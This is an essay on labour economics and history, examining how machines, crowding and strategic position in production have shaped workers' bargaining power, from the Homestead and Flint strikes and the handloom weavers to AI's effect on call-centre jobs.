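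Promotions could explain some of the raises. If a foreman dies and a fitter gets the job, the fitter's pay goes up even if replacing a fitter costs nothing. Colleagues who ranked below the dead worker did gain more. Those who ranked above also seem to have gained, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The larger gains in thin markets matter most for the argument about deskilling. A machine that lets more people do a job should turn a thin market into a thick one, and these results suggest the workers already in the job would lose some of their premium. But the German study compares different occupations and places, and the American one compares different workers in the same firms. Neither follows a job before and after a machine made it easier to learn, so the claim that deskilling takes away the premium hard-to-replace workers earn remains an inference.

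### Homestead, 1892

Those estimates describe the loss of one person. Jäger and colleagues also found that each extra hire costs more when a firm is already hiring heavily. Replacing everyone at once should therefore cost more per worker than replacing one person, and strikers rely on that difference. The Carnegie Steel Company still replaced its workforce at the Homestead steelworks, near Pittsburgh, and the union's defeat there has often served as an example of how machines weakened craft unions.

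Technical change had weakened the Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers. Much of the union's strength came from puddlers, who stirred molten iron by hand and judged by eye when it was ready. Steelmakers using Bessemer converters and open-hearth furnaces did not need puddlers. At Homestead the union represented mainly skilled men such as rollers and heaters, about 800 of some 3,800 workers. The company paid many of them by the ton, and it argued in 1892 that new machinery had raised their output and earnings enough to justify lower rates.

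But the union had won recognition at the same works in 1889, after crowds of strikers turned back the sheriff's deputies and the replacement workers. The company signed a three-year contract. When it ran out in the summer of 1892, the company's chairman, Henry Clay Frick, fenced in the works, locked the workers out and sent for about 300 agents of the Pinkerton detective agency. They arrived by barge on July 6. The workers fought them all day and forced them to surrender, and about ten people died. Six days later the governor of Pennsylvania sent in more than 8,000 militiamen. The company brought in replacements under their protection, and the strike collapsed in November.

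The works acquired new machinery between the two disputes, so the comparison does not hold technique constant. Still, the most obvious difference is that replacements could get through the gates in 1892 but not in 1889. Replacements give an employer an alternative to settling only if they can reach the furnaces. The militia made that possible within days, without making anyone's job easier to learn.

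Once troops had opened the gates, technique probably mattered more than the troops did, because the company still needed people to make steel. It had no puddlers to replace, so it could run the works with supervisors, experienced men from elsewhere and newcomers who learned on the job. It also had a non-union steelworks nearby that could keep producing during the dispute, and the region had plenty of people willing to take the work. The severe depression that began in 1893 can help explain why the union failed to recover, but not why it lost, because the strike was already over.

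On this evidence, machinery made the union's defeat possible, and armed force determined when it happened. No one can measure how much each contributed, but the events of 1889 are hard to explain by the furnaces alone.

### Threatening to automate

An employer can use a machine as a threat in wage negotiations before buying it. Whether the worker then loses the job or takes a pay cut depends on whether wages can adjust. Suppose a machine would produce the same 100 a day as the worker and cost 62 a day to run. The employer would keep 38 with the machine, compared with 35 when it pays the worker 65, so it would replace the worker if the wage were fixed. If the two sides can renegotiate and the worker's fallback is 40, they have a surplus of 22 to divide. An even split lowers the wage to 51. The worker keeps the job at lower pay, and both sides do better than if the machine replaced the worker.

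If a contract or pay scale fixes the wage at 65, the employer installs the machine and gains 3 a day, while the worker moves to another job at 40. The economy is worse off because a machine that costs 62 replaces someone whose next best work is worth only 40. At a wage of 40, the employer would keep 60 after paying the worker and have no reason to install the machine. Rents therefore give employers a reason to automate, and some of the machines they install save them money without making production more efficient.

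A worker in that position could offer to take 51, but may be unable to promise not to ask for 65 again once the employer has turned the machine down. An employer that expects this may automate even when a deal would be better for both sides. So a group of workers strong enough to win high pay gives its employer a reason to look for machines. For example, cotton manufacturers in Manchester commissioned the self-acting spinning mule in the 1820s after trouble with their well-paid spinners. One famous case is not enough to establish how often this happens. A strong union may also be able to keep a machine out or bargain over who runs it.

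Employers may even gain by paying for machines they do not use. Suppose that keeping an idle machine ready costs 10 a day and raises the employer's fallback from 10 to 40. The employer's part of the output rises from 35 to 50, so it gains 5 after paying for the machine. The worker loses 15 because total output is unchanged.

All of this assumes that the worker believes the threat. Employers can easily threaten to automate, and workers have good reason to discount the threat when the employer would lose by carrying it out. The formula may exaggerate the effect here, because it assumes that any improvement in the employer's fallback lowers the wage. Suppose instead that both sides expect to settle eventually, and that the cost of delay has produced the wage of 65. The employer already keeps 35, so it would be worse off using a machine that left it with 30, and the worker can ignore that threat.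 A machine that would leave it with 40 is a credible threat, but the worker can match it by accepting a wage of 60. Under the formula's equal split, the wage would have been 50.

Delays in installing a machine also weaken the employer's threat to replace workers. If installation takes six months and the employer's fallback stays at its old level of 10 until then, it averages 25 over the first year. An equal split gives a wage of 57.5 for that year, compared with 50 if the machine were ready at once. Workers can raise their wage further by making their demands when the order book is full and a gap in production would be most expensive. The threat is also weaker if the employer needs the same workers to explain the job to the people installing the machine.

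An employer's threat to replace workers is much more credible when a competitor already runs the machine than when the machine is only planned. It is also much more credible when the job is so simple that an untrained person could start tomorrow. Deskilling can therefore make the threat credible even if no machine will ever do the whole job.

The effect of threats to automate is hard to measure because a successful threat leaves little evidence. The job still exists, the employer may never install the machine, and the lower pay looks much like the result of a bad year for the industry. The patent and death studies support the premise that replaceability affects pay, but they include no direct observations of employers threatening to automate.

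### The ECB's warning about AI

In a speech in Dublin in October 2026, Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, said that AI's potential to replace certain kinds of workers could weaken workers' bargaining power, hold down wage growth and reduce labour's share of income. WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), a German news article that draws on a Reuters report, adds that Lane thought AI had not yet changed labour market trends.

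Lane was trying to explain why euro area wages were not rising faster even though inflation was about twice the ECB's 2 per cent target. Companies were hiring few people, so employees were less able to insist on a raise to cover higher prices. This is a well-placed economist's judgment about what might be happening, and WinFuture reports no estimate of how much of the slow wage growth, if any, is due to AI.

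Other evidence from Europe shows little replacement. In February 2026, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, told a committee of the European Parliament that AI was raising productivity but not yet causing waves of redundancies (Reuters, *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says*, 2026). A research summary published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, reports early findings that European firms adopting AI became more productive without replacing workers in the short term. It also cites an ECB survey in which firms that used or invested in AI heavily were more likely to take on extra staff.

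This evidence neither contradicts nor supports Lane, because employment could stay the same or grow whether or not the threat of replacement is holding down pay. Lane had already said in a July 2026 speech, published by the ECB, that if AI makes workers more productive, how much their incomes rise depends on their bargaining power and on institutions.

Lane gives two reasons for slow wage growth. Low hiring leaves workers with fewer other jobs to go to if they reject an offer, and AI's potential to replace people gives employers a better alternative to meeting workers' demands. Low hiring could also have causes unrelated to AI, so slow wage growth in a period of high inflation is not enough to establish which of the two is responsible. A better test would compare the pay of people AI could plausibly replace with the pay of similar people it could not, in places where jobs are equally hard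 to find.

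## What workers can fall back on

A worker's pay can fall because of what happens at other firms. If other employers install machines and stop hiring, the worker's fallback in the base case might drop from 40 to 15, which would cut the wage from 65 to 52.5. The wage would fall even though the job takes the same skill and this employer would find the worker no easier to replace.

What workers can fall back on matters most in trades that are easy to enter, where they earn little or no extra pay for being hard to replace. Cotton weaving in early nineteenth-century Britain was such a trade, and weavers' pay collapsed.

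### From shortage to crowding

Making cotton cloth takes two steps: spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, recount how machines transformed spinning decades before weaving. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. The new factories produced large amounts of cheap yarn, but nobody yet had a good machine for weaving it, so weavers working at home on handlooms were suddenly scarce. By some accounts they could earn 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. A memoir from 1828, reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook, describes the years from 1788 to 1803 as the trade's golden age.

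The golden age was over well before 1820.

| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly earnings | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Factory workers, spinning and weaving | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly earnings | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Factory workers in weaving alone | few | 11,000 |

Weavers' earnings varied a good deal because merchants paid them by the piece, but other records show the same collapse. In one district of Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 23 in 1820. Rent and loom repairs took about 5 shillings in both years, so the money left for everything else fell by more than 60 per cent. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes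 and meat.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' earnings mainly on the power loom, a factory weaving machine driven by water or steam. Their own figures make that hard to accept for the early part of the fall. Piece rates for muslin were already dropping after 1800, but in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, and by the mid-1820s it was about seven times as fast. If each of the 14,150 power looms in 1820 did the work of four weavers, together they did the work of about 57,000 people in a trade that was still growing. Weavers' earnings were down to 75 pence in 1830, but about 85 per cent of the fall since 1806 had happened by 1820.

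An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, makes a similar point about the weavers' strike of 1813, which ended with strikers in jail because organising it was a crime. It argues that machinery can't have caused the weavers' distress because the power loom was still at an early stage of development. The threat of machinery probably doesn't explain much of the early fall either, since a merchant could hardly frighten weavers with a loom that was no faster than theirs.

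Crowding explains the early fall better. Almost anyone could learn to weave plain cotton at home, and starting took little money. High pay drew in former spinners and Irish immigrants, among others, and the number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. The sharpest drop in the Lancashire family's earnings, from 52 shillings to 27, came between 1814 and 1816, when the wars with France ended and discharged soldiers needed work. Weavers may also have lowered each other's pay by working harder. By the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. One weaver could make up for a lower piece rate by weaving more cloth, but when they all did so, the extra cloth presumably pushed the rate down again.

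### Why the weavers stayed

In 1820 a cotton factory paid about a quarter more than handloom weaving, yet the number of handloom weavers stayed near 240,000 until 1831. The historian David Landes attributed this to obstinate men who would not trade their independence for factory discipline. E. P. Thompson, a historian of the English working class, was more sympathetic. He pointed out that a weaver's family worked together, ate when it chose, and could talk or sing at the loom, and that entering a mill meant taking orders and losing status.

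Both explanations suggest that a weaver's fallback was worth less than the factory wage. If a weaver would give up 25 pence a week to stay at home, a factory job at 124 pence was worth only 99 to him, which was what he already earned. But most weavers could not have had factory jobs, so the gap in pay doesn't measure how much they valued independence. In 1820 there were 22 handloom weavers for each factory weaving job. Between 1806 and 1820, cotton factories of all kinds added 36,000 workers, while the handloom trade added 56,000. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. According to reports from the time, owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another owner's mill, which would have weakened the fallback of people who did get factory jobs.

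Weavers had little to move to outside cotton. A coal miner earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800, and farm wages only roughly kept up with prices. Going back to the land was hard because landowners had enclosed much of the common land. Economic historians still disagree about when wages across the economy began to rise. They were growing by the 1810s according to the more optimistic price index, but not until the late 1820s or the 1830s according to the one Acemoglu and Johnson prefer. Either way, no other industry was growing fast enough to take in a large share of the weavers.

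Some men moved to other kinds of weaving, where they knew the work, and overcrowded those trades too. *The Industrial Revolution* describes this happening in silk and linen weaving. It also cites W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner in an official inquiry of 1840, who thought that young men were finding better-paid work but old men could not. A weaver's options therefore depended on his age as well as on the labour market. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* reprints the 1827 report of a parliamentary committee on emigration, which linked the surplus of labour in manufacturing districts partly to the shift from handlooms to power looms. Many weavers may have had to emigrate to find an industry with room for them.

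### What had happened to the spinners

People at the time had some reason to expect the weavers to find other work, because displaced spinners seemed to have done so. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought they stopped because weaving took in anyone the machines put out of work. The Hammonds also thought this led many economists of the day to conclude that machinery would always displace workers this painlessly.

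The loss of hand spinning was painless mainly where cotton weaving was booming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that hand spinning of wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people in Britain in 1770, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women. Cotton weaving at its peak employed only a third as many people, including men. There are no national unemployment figures for the period, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work in different places. Around 1770, spinning was available in more than 40 per cent of the places he could compare, and almost all had regular work for women. By the 1830s, none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. In a wider survey of 1,563 parishes in 1834, 14 per cent had no work for women at all.

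These reports can't establish how many women lost work to machines, but they suggest that weaving absorbed cotton spinners in Lancashire, while large numbers of women elsewhere found nothing to replace spinning. The loss could also have affected women who had never relied on spinning for most of their income. Women often spun in the seasons when farms didn't need them. A woman who could earn something from spinning could more easily refuse a bad offer from a farmer, so once that work was gone, the farmer could offer less.

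### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first shared the optimistic view. In 1817 he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. He reasoned that a machine might put stocking-makers out of work, but the capital that had paid their wages would still exist, and its owner would use it to employ people making something else.

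In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and withdrew his earlier opinion on the subject. He now thought replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them. He had missed that a capitalist can spend wage money on a machine instead.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine.

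| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machine | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the middle year, the capitalist owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking the usual £2,000 for personal spending, the capitalist has £5,500 left for wages, so the demand for labour falls by more than half. The capitalist is no worse off, so has no reason to object. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machinery were reasoning correctly from the principles of economics, not from prejudice.

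He had simplified the case to make the principle clear. Machines usually spread gradually, he wrote, and owners tend to buy them with new savings rather than with money they already spend on wages. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and the savings can later pay for more workers. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and no longer employ anyone at home.

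Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had already considered and rejected Barton's argument, so some event is a more likely cause than the argument. From 1819 he also sat on the parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he would have learned how many people could not live on their wages. This explanation is plausible, but Ricardo's chapter never mentions handloom weavers, and no one has found a letter or speech that identifies them as the reason. His example also differs from what happened to the weavers, because his workers lose their jobs when their employer spends the wage money on a machine, while most of the fall in weavers' pay came when power looms were still few and the number of weavers was rising.

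### Crowding or lost craft

The handloom weavers are the best-known example of workers who lost their leverage to a machine. Most of them did work that required little skill, although people often tell their story as the destruction of a craft. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in some passages, but they also write that the trade was easy to enter and generally needed little skill or established expertise. Weavers earned well in the 1790s because there was a shortage of them, but almost anyone could take up the work and reduce that shortage.

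Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that the power loom devalued old skills. This is probably true for people who wove difficult fabrics, and for experienced men who saw factories hire women and children to tend the new looms. But a loss of craft can't explain why ordinary weavers' pay collapsed while nearly all of them still worked at handlooms. Displacement and crowding explain more of the collapse. Better training in weaving would therefore have done little for a weaver in 1820, because too many people could already weave.

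Allen's main argument is that cheap yarn helped bring about the power loom by raising weavers' earnings in the 1790s. Higher earnings made a machine that saved weavers' labour more valuable, so inventors could bring a fairly inefficient loom, which was cheaper to develop, into commercial use. Without that golden age of high earnings, they would have needed a better and more expensive design to make the loom profitable. For instance, a loom that saved one weaver's labour and cost 150 pence a week to run would have been worth using when weavers earned 240 pence a week but not when they earned 99.

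Low pay could therefore also delay mechanization. Some fabrics stayed on the handloom for years because weavers accepted very low pay, though keeping their jobs on those terms was hardly a success. Ricardo had noticed the general pattern, writing that machinery and labour compete constantly and that employers often can't use a machine profitably until wages rise. High wages in a trade thus encouraged inventors to automate it and newcomers to join it, and either could end the high wages.

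### Where call-centre workers go

Like handloom weaving, call-centre work was easy to enter, and for more than a decade it brought large numbers of people in poorer countries into paid office work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so once in the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

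In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Other jobs are therefore available, but only 10.8 per cent of the call-centre workers who move go into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

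There were too few places for weavers in the better-paid work they could have moved to. Former call-centre workers can find other jobs, but usually for less pay. Both fallbacks are weak, and people still answering phones have less reason to turn down a poor offer. Revelio's figures don't establish how much AI contributed to the lower pay, since some people presumably left by choice, and those who left call centres before chatbots may have done no better.

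The outsourcing industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its largest centres. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), the economist J. C. Punongbayan cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services there added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) notes that outsourcing revenue is still rising but employment growth is slowing. In Jamaica, the number of outsourcing companies fell from more than 90 to about 70 in the two years to March 2026, and employment also fell, according to *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change* (Gyles, 2026).

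Job growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out a global decline, because companies can move work between countries while needing fewer people overall. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. Punongbayan also warns that an industry's total job count can't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without it.

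For a worker deciding whether to accept a pay offer, the number of local jobs may matter more than what caused it. A call centre agent in Manila who quits can probably still find another centre that is hiring, while an agent in Jamaica has fewer to try. The same chatbot could therefore weaken the Jamaican agent's bargaining position much more, even if it does exactly the same part of both agents' jobs.

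### One industry or many

The worker's fallback, held fixed so far, depends largely on what other employers pay, and they set wages in similar bargains. Suppose the fallback of 40 in the base case represents a 62 per cent chance of finding another job that pays 65, and nothing otherwise. If one employer gets access to a machine that raises its fallback from 10 to 30, its worker's wage falls to 55. If every employer gets access to the machine, the other jobs pay less too. The worker's fallback then drops to about 31 and the wage to about 51, even though another job is no harder to find.

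Moving to another industry would also become harder as automation spreads. In a hypothetical economy of ten industries with 100 workers each, a machine eliminates half the jobs wherever employers install it. If it reaches one industry, 50 people look for work in the other nine, which employ 900, or about one newcomer for every 18 existing workers. If it reaches five industries at once, 250 people turn to industries that employ 500, or one for every two. If it reaches nine, 450 people compete for work in an industry of 100, and employers there could cut pay even though they haven't automated. Nine times as many industries are affected as in the first case, but the number of newcomers per existing worker is about 80 times as high.

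The order in which machines take over trades also affects what workers can fall back on. Cotton spinners in the 1780s could turn to weaving, the closest trade to their own, because no one had mechanised it. When the weavers needed other work, machines were already doing most of the spinning.

The arithmetic leaves out any new jobs in the unaffected industries, which makes it too pessimistic over a long enough period. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and technology can create new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson credit such work in railways, heavy industry and manufacturing, along with wider voting rights and stronger unions, for British workers' gains after about 1850. Those jobs came too late for most of the handloom weavers. They also depended on tasks that machines could not yet do, and economy-wide substitution would leave no such tasks.

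## The power to stop production

Workers who are easy to replace and have nowhere better to go can still win better terms if a great deal of production stops when they stop work. When a handloom weaver quit, the merchant lost a few pieces of cloth, but a car worker who had learned a simple job in days could hold up everyone further along the assembly line.

Sociologists have distinguished this workplace power from the leverage that comes from scarcity or organisation. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, contrasts organisational power with the "structural" power that workers get from their place in the economy, whether through a labour shortage or a strategic position in a key industry. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a history of labour unrest since 1870, treats scarcity and strategic position as separate sources of power. What Silver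 calls marketplace power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or a way to live without wages, so it works through the fallbacks in Nash's formula.

A single change can weaken workers' marketplace power while strengthening their workplace power, and Silver argues that the assembly line did this. It simplified the work and let employers hire people with no industrial experience, which weakened workers in the labour market. The newcomers also didn't fit easily into the existing craft unions. But a few people could now stop a whole plant, and a stoppage at a plant that made a vital part could halt the whole company. Many observers in the early twentieth century expected the assembly line to destroy the labour movement, and changed their minds only after unions had organised the car industry.

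### Flint, 1936–37

The General Motors factories in Flint, Michigan, are a good test because the workers there had little leverage except their position in production. Murray and Schwartz (2015), in *Moral Economy, Structural Leverage, and Organizational Efficacy*, point out that American unemployment was still 17 per cent in 1936, so GM could have found plenty of replacements for its semi-skilled workers. The workers were also poorly organised when an organiser from the United Auto Workers (UAW) arrived that year. The union had 122 members in Flint out of a possible 45,000, and workers thought most of those members were company spies.

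GM's production system made up for this. The company made many parts in only one place, because coordinating several suppliers was hard when designs changed so often. Managers called a factory that supplied many others a "mother plant", and the workers adopted the term. More than three quarters of GM's production depended on two mother plants, Fisher Body No. 1 in Flint and another Fisher plant in Cleveland.

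Car workers had already seen a small strike at one plant halt work at many others. In 1935 a strike in Toledo, at the only factory making Chevrolet and Pontiac transmissions, idled 17 plants and 32,000 workers within ten days. In late 1936, 1,200 people stopped work at Midland Steel in Detroit, and car plants that used its frames laid off 53,000.

The Cleveland workers sat down at their machines on December 28, 1936, to protest a wage cut. Two days later, fifty workers stopped Fisher Body No. 2, a smaller plant in Flint. That evening GM began loading equipment from Fisher Body No. 1 onto railway cars, apparently to send it to plants where the union was weaker. Union members met across the street during their meal break, then went back in and shut the plant. By staying inside, they kept GM from bringing in replacements or moving the machines.

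On January 11, company guards cut off the heat and food deliveries at Fisher Body No. 2, and the police tried to storm the plant. The strikers drove the police off with fire hoses and one-pound bolts. When the strikers faced a court order to leave the Fisher plants, the union let company spies learn of a planned strike at Chevrolet No. 9. Guards rushed there while other workers took Chevrolet No. 4, the only factory that made Chevrolet engines.

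GM had delivered 50,000 cars in December and made 1,500 in the first week of February. Weekly output had fallen by almost nine tenths, even if the December figure covers the whole month. Ford and Chrysler reached their highest output of the Depression, partly by selling to GM's customers. GM settled on February 11, after 44 days. It agreed to take back the strikers, let workers wear union badges, and bargain only with the UAW for six months in the plants where workers had struck. UAW membership rose from about 20,000 in December 1936 to 400,000 in October 1937.

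Workers' position in production alone can't explain the victory, since GM had assembly lines in the early 1930s, when its workers were worse off but did nothing comparable. Murray and Schwartz attribute the timing partly to anger that GM's profits had recovered while workers' yearly earnings had not. They also credit the union's door-to-door recruiting and its willingness to let local workers decide when to act.

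The state's response was at least as important. At Homestead in 1892, the governor of Pennsylvania sent troops, who opened the gates to replacement workers. Frank Murphy, the governor of Michigan, sent the National Guard to Flint to keep the peace and refused to use it to evict the strikers. If he had acted as Pennsylvania's governor did, the same strikers, whether fifty or a few hundred, might have lost within a week.

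Employers can also redesign production to remove a strategic position. According to a UAW organiser, GM moved 1,500 jobs out of Toledo after the 1935 strike. A second source for every vital part is expensive, but it may be worth it to a company that has just lost six weeks of production.

### What a day's stoppage costs

A simple measure of this kind of leverage is:

strike leverage = employer's loss per day / strikers' loss per day

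During a strike, the employer loses the earnings from whatever it can't produce, plus the extra cost of any stand-ins, minus the wages it no longer pays. Suppose a plant earns 1,000,000 a day before wages and employs 1,000 people at 200 a day each. If a strike shuts the plant, the employer loses 800,000 a day after saving 200,000 in wages. The strikers lose 200,000 a day, so the ratio of the employer's loss to theirs is 4.

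Now suppose the plant is automated enough for supervisors to keep 85 per cent of it running, at an extra cost of 100,000 a day. The employer loses only 50,000 a day, and the ratio falls to 0.25. If the supervisors could keep 95 per cent running, the employer would gain 50,000 for each day of the strike.

Automation can also increase the leverage of the workers who remain. If machines replace 800 of a plant's 1,000 workers but the other 200 can still shut the plant, those 200 have far more leverage than the original 1,000 did.

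| Case | Strikers | Earnings lost per day | Cost of stand-ins | Wages saved | Employer's loss per day | Strikers' loss per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike shuts the plant | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Supervisors keep 85% running | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 0.25 |
| Machines replace 800 workers, but the rest can still shut the plant | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 960,000 | 40,000 | 24 |

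After automation, the remaining workers' leverage depends mainly on whether someone else can keep the plant running without them. The number of jobs that machines eliminate is therefore a poor guide to that leverage.

The ratio leaves out how long each side can hold out. In the first case, an employer with 40 million in reserve can last 50 days, while strikers with 6 million in savings can last 30, so the employer can win despite losing four times as much each day. The ratio also leaves out other people's losses. The 53,000 workers laid off during the Midland Steel strike lost wages too, and a union that needs their support can't ignore those losses for long.

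### Supervisors in the refinery

Oil refinery workers once had an excellent bargaining position. Priest (2018), in *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines*, describes refineries as the choke point between scattered oil wells and petrol buyers. Shutting one down and restarting it was also slow and dangerous. In 1945 the first industry-wide strike closed refineries on the Gulf Coast, President Truman ordered the Navy to seize them, and the workers got an 18 per cent raise. A month-long strike in 1952 shut a third of the country's refining capacity and won a 15 per cent raise.

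By the late 1950s, remote controls, automatic controls and better sensors had reduced the number of valves and gauges that workers had to check by hand. During a strike in 1959, Standard Oil of Indiana used engineers, clerks and supervisors to restart several units. The strikers returned after 191 days and accepted a contract that let the company assign work across craft lines. Gulf Oil then used 600 supervisors and technical staff to run part of its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and the union there accepted the company's terms after six weeks.

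The largest confrontation began on August 19, 1962, when about 5,200 workers struck Shell's refineries and chemical plants in Illinois, Louisiana and Texas. Engineers, researchers, accountants and secretaries took safety training and worked twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. Priest writes that within three months the refineries were running close to capacity with half the usual number of people.

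Shell may have overstated how much it produced during the strike. In an October bulletin to its staff, Shell (1962) put output at 125,000 barrels a day at Wood River, Illinois, and 120,000 at Norco, Louisiana, which it described as full capacity. But according to *The Sixties*, a local history by the Madison County Historical Society, the strike shut Wood River completely for two months, and supervisors then got it only partly running. Shell (1962) also acknowledged in a November bulletin that one of Wood River's cracking units, which break heavy oil into petrol, had not run since the strike began. Even by the local account, the refinery was producing again long before the strike there ended, after more than five months.

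The Norco workers went back after six months with a 5 per cent raise, which Shell (1963) described as the established pattern for the industry. Unions elsewhere had already won the same raise, and a worker would need ten years of it to earn back the pay lost in the strike. The Houston workers held out for almost a year. Shell got more freedom to assign and contract out work, and cut about 890 jobs across the three sites.

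The cost to Shell is harder to establish. It paid for long shifts, and its engineers and researchers weren't doing their usual jobs. About half the employees in its refineries and chemical plants did maintenance of some kind, and Shell could put off much of that work for a few months, but not indefinitely. Running the refineries with half the staff therefore didn't prove that the other half were unnecessary.

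Accidents are another potential loss for the employer. When Mobil planned to run its refinery in Torrance, California, with about 300 managers and non-union staff during a 1988 strike, the union warned that the plant would be unsafe without its members. The Los Angeles Times' *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike* reports that the refinery had had an explosion and fire the previous November, and that Mobil insisted the operation would be safe. A small chance of disaster hardly affects the employer's loss on an ordinary day, but it could outweigh everything else in the employer's calculation.

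Priest concludes that automation had made the threat to shut refineries hollow. The evidence that automation weakened the threat is convincing, but other conditions had changed too. The strikes of 1945 and 1952 came when the government urgently needed fuel, while Shell's came during a slump in oil profits, when lost output cost the company less. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 had also let companies classify more employees as supervisors, outside the union, which helped them find people to stand in for strikers. Strikes could still win concessions. In 1969 more than 50,000 refinery workers struck for 38 days, and although companies again kept plants running, they agreed to stop requiring employees to contribute to their pensions.

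### Telephone calls without operators

Telephone companies automated their main service even more thoroughly. When 200,000 workers struck the Bell System in 1968, Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns. A union negotiator in New York had no trouble dialling the union's president in Washington. But according to the DC1968 Project's *19 April 1968 & Communications Workers of America Strike*, striking switchboard operators in Washington disrupted long-distance calls and requests for information. Both accounts could be accurate if the strike disrupted many of the calls that needed an operator but not those that customers dialled themselves.

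The 1968 strike lasted 18 days. In 1971 about 38,000 workers struck New York Telephone for 218 days. Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone*, an account by one of the strikers, calls the strike a defeat and describes the skills and jobs that workers then lost to new technology. But the settlement helped the union obtain national bargaining in 1974, according to NYU Libraries, which hold the union's records. The records include a union handbook from those years on how to conduct an effective strike "in an Automated Industry".

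The national telephone strike of 1983 shows which work the machines could not cover. By then, 97 per cent of basic telephone service was automatic, and Surf Wiki puts the number of strikers at 675,000 at the strike's peak. Managers filled in as operators. One of them recalls in POTs and PANs' *Telecom Strikes* that he got a crash course at a St. Louis centre with about sixty operator positions, where the boards were flashing with waiting calls. Repairs and installations were harder to cover, especially after Hurricane Alicia hit Texas in the second week. APWU (2025), a postal workers' union, credits the decline in service with getting AT&T to settle after 22 days, though a union has reason to favour that explanation.

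Automation delayed the damage from a telephone strike but did not prevent it. Calls still went through on the first day, but broken lines and unfilled orders piled up. Printers could hurt a newspaper in one night because it could not sell the missed edition later, while telephone workers had to wait for the backlog to grow. In 1989, 60,000 workers at NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and New England, struck for 17 weeks. ZNetwork's *How a Telephone Workers Strike 30 Years Ago Aided Fight for Single* calls the result one of the decade's few big strike victories.

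Competition later made delays during a strike more expensive for telephone companies. *Worker Resistance*, an activist account of the 1998 telephone strikes on the Marxists Internet Archive, argues that business customers who couldn't get a new line installed could now go to a rival. GM had earlier lost customers to Ford in the same way.

### Fewer dockers, larger cargoes

Silver cites docks, along with railways and airports, as places where a small group of workers can disrupt a whole economy that depends on exports. Containers made the group at the docks smaller. Gangs of dockers had loaded goods by hand, piece by piece, until cranes began to lift the same goods in large steel boxes.

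On the Pacific coast, the dockers' union accepted the machines in return for a share of the gains. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers could drop rules that required larger gangs or repeated handling of the same cargo. In exchange, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered dockers. The agreement did little for people who might have entered the trade after the existing dockers it protected.

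The remaining dockers resembled the 200 workers in the last row of the table. When employers locked out about 10,500 of them in 2002, 29 ports closed, and after ten days the federal government went to court to reopen them. The dockers' contract covered the whole coast, so a ship could not simply unload at the next harbour. Without that organisation, they would have had much less bargaining power.

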